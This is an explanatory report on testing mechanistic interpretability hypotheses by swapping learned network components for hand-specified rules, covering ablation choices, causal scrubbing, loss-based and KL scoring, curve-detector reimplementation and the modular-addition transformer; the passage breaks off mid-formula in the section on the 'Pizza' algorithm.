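# Testing interpretability hypotheses by replacing learned components with hand-specified ones

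## What does it mean to replace a learned component with a hand-specified one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers propose explanations of what each part of a network does. One way to test an explanation is to replace the part with a version written by hand from that explanation, then run the network again. If the explanation is good, the network should behave much as it did before. The handwritten part is a hand-specified replacement, and the experiment is a replacement test.

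### Weights, activations and components

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the input. A researcher can overwrite a weight matrix once, or overwrite an activation each time the network runs.

Most of the networks that matter here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Together, these vectors are called the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared channel, where the token embeddings go in first and each attention head and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block then reads from the stream, does its computation and adds the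 result back. Replacement is practical because the results are added. One can subtract a single head's output, add something else, and leave every other part's weights alone, although later parts will then receive a different input.

Attention heads carry information between positions, while MLP blocks, which are made of neurons, work on one position at a time. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses w for a neuron's read vector and c for its write vector. The neuron takes the dot product of w with its input, passes the result through a fixed curve, multiplies c by the output, and adds the product to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Here, "component" means any part that a researcher can overwrite: a head, a neuron, a layer, a weight matrix,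 or the attention pattern inside a head.

### How an attention head works

From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices. These are the query, the key and the value. For each pair of positions the head then takes the dot product of the query at the receiving position with the key at the sending position, which gives a score. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding up to one. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, write the whole step as

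A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q and K stack the queries and keys of all positions and d is the length of a key vector. (The division by √d keeps the scores small enough that the softmax still passes a usable training signal.) The table A is the attention pattern. Row i, column j holds the share that position i takes from position j, and in models that write text from left to right the entries for later positions are zero.

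The rest of the head uses this table to mix the values, and then multiplies by a learned output matrix:

output = A V W_O

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stressed that an attention head performs two separable computations. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, while the values and output matrix determine what information it takes and how it writes that information at the destination. A researcher can therefore replace the attention pattern A with a hand-specified table and leave V and W_O as trained. Many replacement tests on heads do this, and a good result supports a claim about where the head gets its information, but not about what that information is.

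### What counts as a hypothesis

In this setting, a hypothesis is a claim about what a component computes that is precise enough to write down as a rule, a formula or a program. For example, "every position takes everything from the position just before it" fixes every entry of A for every possible input, once we also specify what the first token should do, since nothing comes before it. "This head deals with grammar" is too vague to determine the entries of A.

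Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. They complain that researchers have often treated the descriptions as conclusions. They list building handmade replacement parts as one of several ways to validate a description.

### Four places a substitute can come from

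A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as Oskin points out, so even deleting a component means replacing its output with some number. That number can be a constant, or it can come from the same network running on another input, a second trained model, or a rule that a researcher wrote.

The simplest hand-specified replacement is a constant. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Michel and colleagues (2019) with introducing it for attention heads. Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into this average and the deviation from it on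 the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Many researchers prefer mean ablation because there is no particular reason to think that zero is a neutral value for a component.

The substitute can also be a real activation from the same network. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies a component's value from one run into the other. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from a prompt asking for the capital of Italy into a run on a prompt asking for the capital of France. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Resampling ablation also copies in a value from a second input, but that input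 is random and the purpose is to destroy the information the component carried while keeping its values realistic.

The choice among zero, mean and resampling seems to matter more in some experiments than in others. Li and Subramani removed sets of heads and MLP blocks from five language models on six tasks, and the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. When Oskin removed the components that carry a given prediction, the three methods also gave similar results, changing the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. But when Oskin kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Most of what the model writes at a position counts against the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing the rest of the network removes that opposition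 too, which makes the remaining components look more sufficient than they are.

A learned surrogate is a second model trained to imitate part of the first. The best-known example is confusingly called a "replacement model". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds it by training a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparsely active units, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP blocks in a language model. The language model then runs with the transcoder in place of those blocks. On an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder left the top next-token prediction unchanged on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the model. People read the trained units afterwards and describe them. The transcoder doesn't use these descriptions to compute its outputs, so a good match with the original outputs is little evidence that the descriptions are accurate.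 Ameisen and colleagues themselves warn that the surrogate may use different mechanisms from the original. Oskin avoids such tools because a fitted explainer is another model that one has to understand first.

This report is about the remaining kind of substitute, the researcher's own rule. For example, Hayes and colleagues use programs that receive only the text of a sentence and return a complete attention pattern. They insert this pattern in place of A and leave the head's values and output matrix unchanged. A language model wrote these programs, so "hand-specified" doesn't strictly mean written by hand. A substitute counts as hand-specified if its form comes from a stated hypothesis and not from training, even if the author has fitted a constant or two inside it.

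Some similar work fixes a component without specifying it by hand. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) also overwrites A with a fixed table without overwriting the values. But the table comes from attention statistics that the researchers collected on a set of calibration inputs partway through training, and the value and output matrices keep learning afterwards. The experiment can show that a head does well enough with a frozen pattern, but it doesn't test an explanation, because nobody has said what the pattern is for.

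In causal theory, a hard intervention holds a variable at a chosen value, and a soft intervention changes the rule that produces the variable. Geiger (2025) treats both as replacing a mechanism. Zero ablation is a hard intervention. Replacing a component with a hand-written rule is a soft intervention because the rule still responds to the input, and it must respond correctly.

### An example with three tokens

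In an invented example, a head processes the sentence "the cat sat", and each value is a single number: 1 for "the", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "sat". The output matrix multiplies by one, so it has no effect. At the position of "sat", the scores after division by √d are 0, 2.08 and 0. Their exponentials are about 1, 8 and 1, and dividing these by their sum of 10 gives the last row of the pattern, (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The head's output at "sat" is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.5.

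A researcher who sees that row might guess that the head attends to the previous token. The guess and two cruder substitutes give these outputs:

| Substitute | Row for "sat" | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the learned head) | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3.5 |
| "Attend to the previous token" | 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| Uniform attention | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.33 |
| Zero ablation | no row | 0 |

The rule predicts 4 and the head outputs 3.5, so the rule nearly reproduces the head's output. The residual, meaning the true output minus the predicted one, is −0.5 because the real head gives a fifth of its weight to the other two tokens. How much this difference matters depends on what the later layers do with it, so researchers score the test by the behaviour of the whole network.

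Uniform attention tests whether it matters where the head takes its information from. If the network ran as well on 2.33 as on 4, its performance under the previous-token rule would not be evidence for that rule, since a pattern that weights all tokens equally would have worked just as well. Zero ablation tests whether the network needs the head's contribution at all. The two tests can give different results. If all three tokens had the value 3, every row that sums to one would give an output of 3, whether or not the row was right, and only zero ablation would change the output.

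The researcher could also soften the rule to "put 0.8 on the previous token and spread the rest evenly". The output is then exactly 3.5 and the residual is zero. But the 0.8 came from the row that the rule is supposed to explain, so the match on this sentence isn't evidence for the rule, and the researcher has to test it on other sentences.

The test needs other sentences anyway, because "attend to the second token" and "attend to the nearest noun" also give 4 here. If we add "down" to the end, the previous token at that position is "sat", while the other two rules still pick "cat".

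The same ambiguity turns up in real models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". They found heads that copy information from the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" beside it, and they label this step a "previous token" head. But when they broke down the attention scores, most of the contribution came from a match between a first name at the receiving position and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the sending one. They had set aside information about position, so the two descriptions may both be partly right. "Attend to the previous token" and "attend from a first name to the title in front of it" both make the head attend from "Sally" to "Aunt", but in a sentence with no names, only the previous-token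 rule still picks out a token.

### Why anyone wants such a test

Interpretability researchers can easily produce explanations, even for networks that contain nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard analysis of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper collects cases where common interpretability methods gave plausible-looking results on networks with random weights. In its own small demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, which had never learned anything about sentiment, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and did better than a trivial baseline.

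Kadem and Zheng distinguish plausible explanations, which match what people expect, from faithful ones, which correctly predict how the network will behave when somebody intervenes on it. An English description can be plausible for a long time without anyone finding out whether it is faithful. If a head is said to "track the subject of the sentence", a sympathetic reader can make most attention patterns fit, because the description doesn't specify any attention weights. Hayes and colleagues claim that programs have the advantage because they can be plugged into the network, while an English description can't. A program must return a weight for every pair of tokens, including in sentences its author never thought about, and the network then has to run on those weights.

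## How is a replacement test run and scored?

### From a hypothesis to three runs

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a function, φ, which takes an input x and returns the value that the component should have on it. The researcher must also decide what information φ can use. Hayes and colleagues give their programs only the text, so the programs can't use anything the network has computed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the probability of a word when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. The rule for this head depends on what the earlier layers predict, so it takes the residual stream just before the head as input. This is legitimate, but the rule then explains only the head, not the computation before it.

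The next step is to choose the site, the exact quantity that φ will overwrite. An attention head has several possible sites. At the attention pattern, φ has to return rows of weights that sum to one. At the scores that go into the softmax, φ can return any numbers, and only the differences within a row matter, because adding a constant to the whole row leaves the pattern unchanged. At the head's output, φ has to return a full vector (768 numbers per position in GPT-2 small), so the hypothesis must cover what the head writes as well as where its information comes from. For a neuron, the natural site is the activation, a single number per position. If the replacement is a set of handwritten weights, the same numbers have to work for every input.

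The researcher should also say what stays learned, because the test gives no evidence that anyone understands those parts. For an attention pattern, those parts include the later layers as well as the head's own value and output matrices, and the later layers respond to whatever the substitute sends them. McDougall and colleagues narrowed this down by looking only at what their head contributes directly to the final prediction. They had found that most of its effect on the loss takes this direct route. (A language model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Researchers average it over a large sample of text.)

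Many rules contain free constants, like the 0.8 in "put 0.8 on the previous token". Researchers can fit these, but not on the data used to score the test. Fitting made a big difference for McDougall and colleagues. In a stricter version of their test, they recomputed the head's attention to each earlier word using only the part of the residual stream that predicts that word. This recovered 25% of the head's effect. The worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words, so they let the rule use predictions of closely related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms. They also fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the model's vocabulary, without using the test set. Together, these changes raised the recovered share to 61%.

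GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so that is about 100,000 fitted numbers. Using separate test data rules out the possibility that these numbers were simply fitted to the test sentences. But the idea of suppressing repeated words doesn't predict what the scale for "Berkeley" should be, and the 61% covers both changes together, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to the stated rule.

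Picking the best of several candidate rules is a kind of fitting too. Hayes and colleagues have a language model write a program and then revise it, and they keep whichever version matches the head better on held-out sentences. Because those sentences were used to choose the program, they no longer count as held-out data for testing it. A clean design therefore needs separate data for writing the rule, for fitting it or choosing among candidates, and for the test.

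Finally, the researcher runs three versions of the network on the same test inputs: intact, with φ in place, and with the same site ablated. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* shows why the third run is necessary. In that 2025 paper, a language model predicted how active each neuron would be from a written explanation of it, and the experimenters replaced the real activations with these predictions. The loss went up by about as much as when they replaced the layer's whole output with zeros. Without that comparison, the explanations might have seemed to capture part of what the layer does.

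Comparing replacements at the same site takes care with attention heads, because when Hayes and colleagues zero a head, they remove its values as well as its attention pattern. A program could therefore beat zero ablation just because the trained values are still there and its pattern is tolerable. Inserting another pattern while keeping the values is a closer comparison. Hayes and colleagues also tried this with a program from a different functional category, and it did far more damage than zeroing the head, so zero ablation is the harder of their two comparisons to beat. A uniform or average pattern would also keep the values, but without directing attention to the wrong tokens.

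### What to do with the residual

However good φ is, the component's real activation a(x) will differ from it. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a testing method called causal scrubbing, and the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* suggests rewriting the activation as a sum:

a(x) = φ(x) + [a(x) − φ(x)]

The rewritten network is extensionally equivalent to the original, meaning it gives the same output on every input considered. The part in brackets is the residual. The researcher then claims that only φ(x) carries information that matters for the behaviour under study. If φ is a bad estimate, the residual will contain some of that information, and altering it will make the network perform worse.

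There are three ways to alter the residual. In the "the cat sat" example, the previous-token rule predicted 4 and the residual was −0.5. Dropping the residual sends 4 to the later layers. Fixing it at its mean over a reference set, say −0.3, sends 3.7. Replacing it with the residual from a random other sentence, say +0.2, sends 4.2.

Dropping the residual is the simplest option, but it can mislead in both directions. If the head always adds a constant that later layers rely on, a rule that is right about everything that varies will still fail. If the residual is mostly noise, removing it can make the network better than it was, and the rule gets credit for the improvement. Using the mean residual restores the constant, but the mean is itself fitted (768 numbers for a head's output in GPT-2 small) and should come from separate data. Using a residual from another input keeps the usual size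 and variety of the errors and breaks only their connection to the current input. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix recommends this last option over zeroing. If the residual is unrelated noise, the errors land on different examples but the average loss stays about the same. If another part of the network was compensating for those errors, the loss rises, which shows that the hypothesis left something out.

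Redwood Research's main *Causal Scrubbing* post applies the rewriting to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. For one head, φ turns the proportion of open parentheses into a predicted output, and the residual comes from another string chosen at random. In the same post's work on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, φ is the output that three early heads would have if each position attended only to itself, which is a hand-specified attention pattern within a larger hypothesis.

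The third option is awkward for attention patterns because sentences have different lengths, and adding one sentence's residual to another's predicted pattern can produce negative weights. Hayes and colleagues overwrite the whole pattern, which amounts to dropping the residual. McDougall and colleagues set whatever their rule leaves out to its mean.

### Causal scrubbing

The φ rewriting is one step in a more general method called causal scrubbing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues write in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the work, that ordinary ablations are good for testing which components matter but not what information each one processes. Causal scrubbing is meant to test both.

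A hypothesis here has three parts. The first is a graph of the network's computation, which the researcher may rewrite as long as it still gives the same output for every input. The second is a simpler graph, the interpretation, with nodes a person can understand. The third is a correspondence that matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. The researcher only has to specify which inputs should be interchangeable at each node, not what any activation should be.

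Redwood Research illustrates this with a toy network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D checks whether either is true. Node C and the third number don't matter. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Draw a reference input at random and start at the network's output.
2. For each node that feeds the current one and has a counterpart in the interpretation, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on the counterpart's value. This input becomes the reference for that node.
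3. For the feeding nodes that have no counterpart, draw one random input with no conditions and take all their activations from it.
4. Keep going back through the network until every path reaches an input, then compute forwards from the values collected.
5. Score the result against the label of the original reference, and average over many draws.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). For D, we choose an input where at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4). To match (8, 0, 4), A then gets an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and B gets one whose second number is not, such as (2, 3, 6). C can get any input. The network then computes its answer from pieces of several unrelated inputs, and if the hypothesis is right, the average loss should hardly change. For the parenthesis classifier, the most detailed hypothesis combined up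 to 51 inputs in a single run.

Every swap uses an activation that the network really produced, and the swaps follow mechanically from the hypothesis, so the researcher has less room to choose a convenient test. However, the method tests a weaker claim than a formula would make, and it can't tell apart two features that always occur together in the data. It also allows swaps only between inputs that agree exactly. If a node holds a continuous quantity, there may be no other input with the same value, in which case nothing changes and the hypothesis isn't tested. The φ rewriting helps because φ supplies the value and the residual can come from any input. The method can also be slow. One of the developers confirms in the comments that the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

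### Why resample?

Redwood Research takes the claim that a part of the network "doesn't matter" to mean that its activation carries no information relevant to the task, although the network may still depend on the activation's usual range of values. Replacing the activation with an enormous number could therefore disrupt the network even if the claim were true. Resampling tests only the claim, because it replaces the activation with its value on a random other input, which is within the usual range. Zero and mean ablation also change the range.

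The appendix gives three objections to those cruder methods. The first is that the zero vector or the mean may be unlike anything the later layers have received. For example, if the real activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty middle.

The second objection is that mean ablation can affect the score arbitrarily. For example, a network that predicts a quantity might happen to give higher answers when an irrelevant module's output is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation would then improve the score on data where the network's predictions are usually too low, but worsen it where they are usually too high, making the module look important.

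The third is that a constant removes variation that the network may have to handle. The appendix describes a hypothetical network trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training. The network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but when M2 outputs zero it uses M3 instead and performs almost as well. Zeroing M2 therefore makes the network switch to M3, and M2 seems to do nothing. Resampling M2 gives it an output that is wrong but not zero, so the network keeps using M2 and performance drops.

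These are toy cases, and Li and Subramani found a high correlation between zero and mean ablation, which suggests that the choice may not always matter much. Resampling can also change a replacement's score. It gives the model a wrong signal, which often does more harm than a missing one, so the ablation effect used as the baseline may be larger.

### Scores based on loss

Redwood Research scores its hypotheses by the percentage of loss recovered:

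loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_intact)

L_intact is the ordinary loss, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs so that each is paired with the wrong input. A score of 100% means the swaps didn't change the loss. The score can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and according to the appendix it is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

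One reason is that the shuffled baseline is easy to beat. A network that is confidently wrong has a higher loss than one that gives each label a probability equal to its share of the data. For the parenthesis classifier, the most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, but the loss was still 1.22. A model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced strings in the data, would have had a loss of 0.57.

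The baseline also suits explanations of a whole behaviour better than explanations of one component. For example, a language model might have a loss of 3.00 and a shuffled loss of 9.00. If removing a head raises the loss to 3.20, the model still scores 97% without it.

A more basic problem is that average loss doesn't measure whether the network still gives the same answers. In the discussion below the appendix, a reader imagines a network that has learned sin(x), which the researcher scores on data where the correct answer is always 0. A substitute that computed cos(x) would have the same average squared error, and so a perfect score, although its outputs would be quite different. One reply was that the researcher could choose a measure that compares the outputs directly. But an explanation can match every output and still leave out part of the network's computation. If the network actually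 computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with a single sin(x) gives the same outputs but omits two of the three terms.

### Comparing the predictions themselves

For language models, the usual direct comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the intact network gives token i the probability pᵢ, and the altered network gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it doesn't require knowing the correct next token. The related Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set with the average of the two, so their order doesn't matter. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence in one of its tests. That test replaces a neuron's real activations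 with a language model's guesses, which are based on a written explanation.

KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the intact network assigns low probability. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.001 and the replacement halves it, spreading the difference over all the other tokens. The loss on that token rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. McDougall and colleagues note that their rule handles such cases badly because it acts only on words that already have a high probability. KL divergence also penalizes helpful changes as well as harmful ones, and it requires the hypothesis to account for the network's noise. For these two reasons, the appendix recommends loss instead.

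### Effect explained

McDougall and colleagues turn the divergence into a score by comparing it with an ablation:

effect explained = 1 − D_replaced / D_ablated

Each D is the average KL divergence from the intact network, measured with the replacement in place for one and with the component ablated for the other. The same formula works with increases in loss. For example, if the loss is 3.00 for the intact network, 3.05 with the replacement, and 3.20 with the component ablated, then the replacement raises the loss by 0.05 and ablation raises it by 0.20. The effect explained is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 75%.

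If the ablated loss had been 3.06, the same replacement would have scored 1 − 0.05/0.06, or 17%. The two ablated losses could even come from ablating the same component in different ways, one by resampling and one by the mean, so a score means little unless the researcher says which ablation was used. Self-repair, where other components make up for the missing one, also lowers the score by shrinking the denominator.

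In the table, the replaced loss stays at 3.05 while the ablated loss varies. The last column allows for an error of 0.01 either way in each measurement of damage.

| Ablated loss | Damage from ablation | Effect explained | Range with error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.20 | 0.20 | 75% | 68% to 81% |
| 3.06 | 0.06 | 17% | −20% to 43% |
| 3.01 | 0.01 | −400% | −100% down to no limit |
| 3.00 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
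| 2.98 | −0.02 | 350% | 233% to 700% |

By the third row, the score reflects measurement error more than the hypothesis. In the last row, the component was slightly harmful, so removing it helped, and a replacement that made the network worse scores 350%. Researchers should therefore report the raw losses with the percentage, and shouldn't compute the percentage when the ablation effect is close to zero.

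Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads in the language model TinyLlama with programs, starting with the heads whose patterns the programs matched best. Until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads, the network ran about as well with the programs as it did with those heads zero-ablated. They think many of these heads were attention sinks, which put most of their weight on a token such as the first one and contribute little. The network's performance up to that point is therefore hardly evidence for the programs.

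The score also depends on how the results are averaged. McDougall and colleagues found that the head they studied makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. When they averaged the changes in loss with their signs, so that gains and losses cancelled, their rule explained 82% of the head's effect. When they averaged the sizes of the changes, it explained 45%. They suspect this figure is so low because the head does little in many cases, since the rule explained 73.3% in the percentile with the most extreme changes in loss. Their headline figure, 76.9%, came from using KL divergence.

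### Overlap between attention patterns

Hayes and colleagues compare a program's pattern B with the real pattern A before they run the network on it. They use intersection over union:

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Bᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over all pairs of positions. For the invented row (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the previous-token rule's (0, 1, 0), the smaller entries from each position add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the score is 0.67. Uniform attention gets 0.36. Because every row sums to one, misplacing a fraction t of the weight gives a score of (1 − t)/(1 + t). The score therefore falls quickly at first, dropping to 0.82 when a tenth of the weight is misplaced.

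The formula treats all attention weight as equally important. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on the first token, whose value is close to zero, and 0.1 on the one word that the prediction depends on. A rule that puts everything on the first token scores 0.82 even though it misses the only thing the head does. Every valid rule also automatically gets credit for the first row, because in a left-to-right model the first position can attend only to itself.

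Hayes and colleagues use the overlap to select the best-matching programs, then put those programs into the network and measure the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Across their pairs of heads and programs, a higher overlap went with a smaller rise, so overlap is a quick way to discard bad programs. But a program can also closely match a head that hardly matters to the network, as the attention sinks show.

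### How high is high enough?

None of these measures has a natural pass mark, so one way to judge a score is to try the rule on components it wasn't written for. McDougall and colleagues applied their test to every head in the last three layers of GPT-2 small. The head they had studied scored highest, but the rule's two halves, one restricting where the head attends and the other what it writes, also recovered more than 50% for many other heads. The 76.9% should therefore be compared with the same procedure's results for other heads rather than with zero.

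Some months after the causal scrubbing post, a co-author commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. They would have been inclined to believe an explanation that scored 95%, but they couldn't tell whether a lower score meant that an explanation was mostly right with small gaps or basically wrong. They suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the network fail.

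## What happened when weights and neurons were replaced by hand-written ones?

### Curve detectors from a Python program

One early attempt to write weights by hand involved InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, which respond to a curved edge at a particular angle in their part of the image. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds these neurons from simpler ones, then wrote the weights for their own set of curve detectors by hand.

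On their account, the first layers detect edges, the next ones combine edges into lines and gentle curves, and a later layer combines those into curve detectors. Each curve detector has positive weights on lines tangent to its curve. The ten detectors follow the same plan at different angles, so an explanation of one, once rotated, covers the rest. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Olah calls this a "clean room reimplementation", a term for rewriting software without seeing the original code. Not seeing the original matters here because copied weights would have worked even if nobody understood them.

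Cammarata and colleagues then showed both sets of neurons synthetic images of curves. The handmade neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the explanation is right about shape, but the synthetic curves vary mainly in the properties it covers. Unlike the handmade neurons, the trained ones can also detect curves when colour and texture change.

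Comparing responses doesn't test replacement, because the rest of InceptionV1 never runs on the handmade neurons. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that the team did insert them into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its performance. But Nanda doesn't give the accuracy with the handmade neurons or the accuracy with the curve detectors removed, and one needs both to compute the effect explained. The case is therefore stronger evidence about what the curve neurons respond to than about how well InceptionV1 runs on substitutes.

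### How a small transformer adds

Exact figures are available for a much smaller network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to do addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised those, but it began to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

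The hypothesis is that the network places numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. If each step is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19°, then 100 is at 318.6° and 50 is at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. This is the correct answer modulo 113 because each full turn is 113 steps and returns to the same point on the circle.

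The network can't add angles directly, so it works with their sines and cosines. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

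The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. One frequency isn't enough because some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network mainly uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the one that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

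Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by applying Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into waves, to the trained weights. The map from neurons to output scores used almost only the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. These give ten directions in neuron activation space, and the hypothesis specifies what the network should compute along each.

### The substitutions

Nanda and colleagues then altered the network in several ways and measured the loss each time:

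| Change | Loss | Relative to intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 3% higher |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) terms in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ | 77% lower |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% lower |
| Remove the ten predicted directions | 5.27 | 22 million times higher |
| Remove all other frequencies from the output scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ | 70% lower |
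| Replace the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 80% lower |

The polynomial test is the clearest case of a hand-specified replacement. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation with a degree-two polynomial in cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), using only one of the five frequencies. Such a polynomial has at most 15 coefficients and has to match the neuron on 12,769 inputs, so overfitting is not much of a concern. The choice of neurons is a bigger concern, because they replaced only the 433 for which the polynomial explained over 85% of the variance. The other 79 kept their real activations. The result shows that the formula is good enough for the neurons it fits well, which are most of the layer, but not that the network could run on formulas alone.

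The stricter version drops most of each polynomial, including terms like cos(wa) on its own, which play no part in the final answer according to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were wrong about these terms, removing them should have hurt the network, but the loss fell by 77%.

The two tests on directions are ablations rather than handwritten replacements, because the activations that remain are the network's own. Keeping only the ten directions doesn't hurt performance, while removing them gives a loss of 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

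For the last row, Nanda and colleagues replaced the output scores with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, fitting only the five weights. This formula replaces the entire network, so its success confirms a description of the outputs but gives little evidence of how the layers produce them.

### A better loss is not a closer match

A 77% fall in loss isn't necessarily a better result than a 3% rise, because a calculator would get the loss to zero without resembling the transformer at all.

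The changes are also tiny in absolute terms. At a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 0.99999976, which rises to about 0.99999994 after the stricter substitution. If we take the loss of 5.27 as the ablation baseline, the effect explained is 100% to several decimal places for both substitutions, so we can't use that score to distinguish them either.

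The output scores are more informative. The five cosines explain 95% of their variance, and the formula omits the other 5%. Since the formula has a lower loss than the network, this remainder seems to make the network slightly worse at addition. It may partly be left over from memorisation. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then built the trigonometric mechanism between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, and then lost most of what it had memorised. Any remaining memorisation would help on the training pairs but increase errors on others. Whatever its cause, a faithful account of this network would have to include the remainder, even if it makes the network worse at addition.

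Nanda and colleagues applied the same restriction to earlier versions of the network, keeping only the predicted terms in the output scores. The loss under this restriction began to fall while the ordinary test loss was still flat. This is some of the better evidence for the hypothesis, because they formed it from the finished network and could then use it to detect a gradual change during training that the usual measurements missed.

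### The Clock and the Pizza

Later work found a second algorithm for the same task. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the angle-adding algorithm the "Clock" and found another, the "Pizza", in some transformers trained on modular addition.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between a and b, so doubling its angle gives the angle of a + b. However, the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For one frequency, the score for an answer c is

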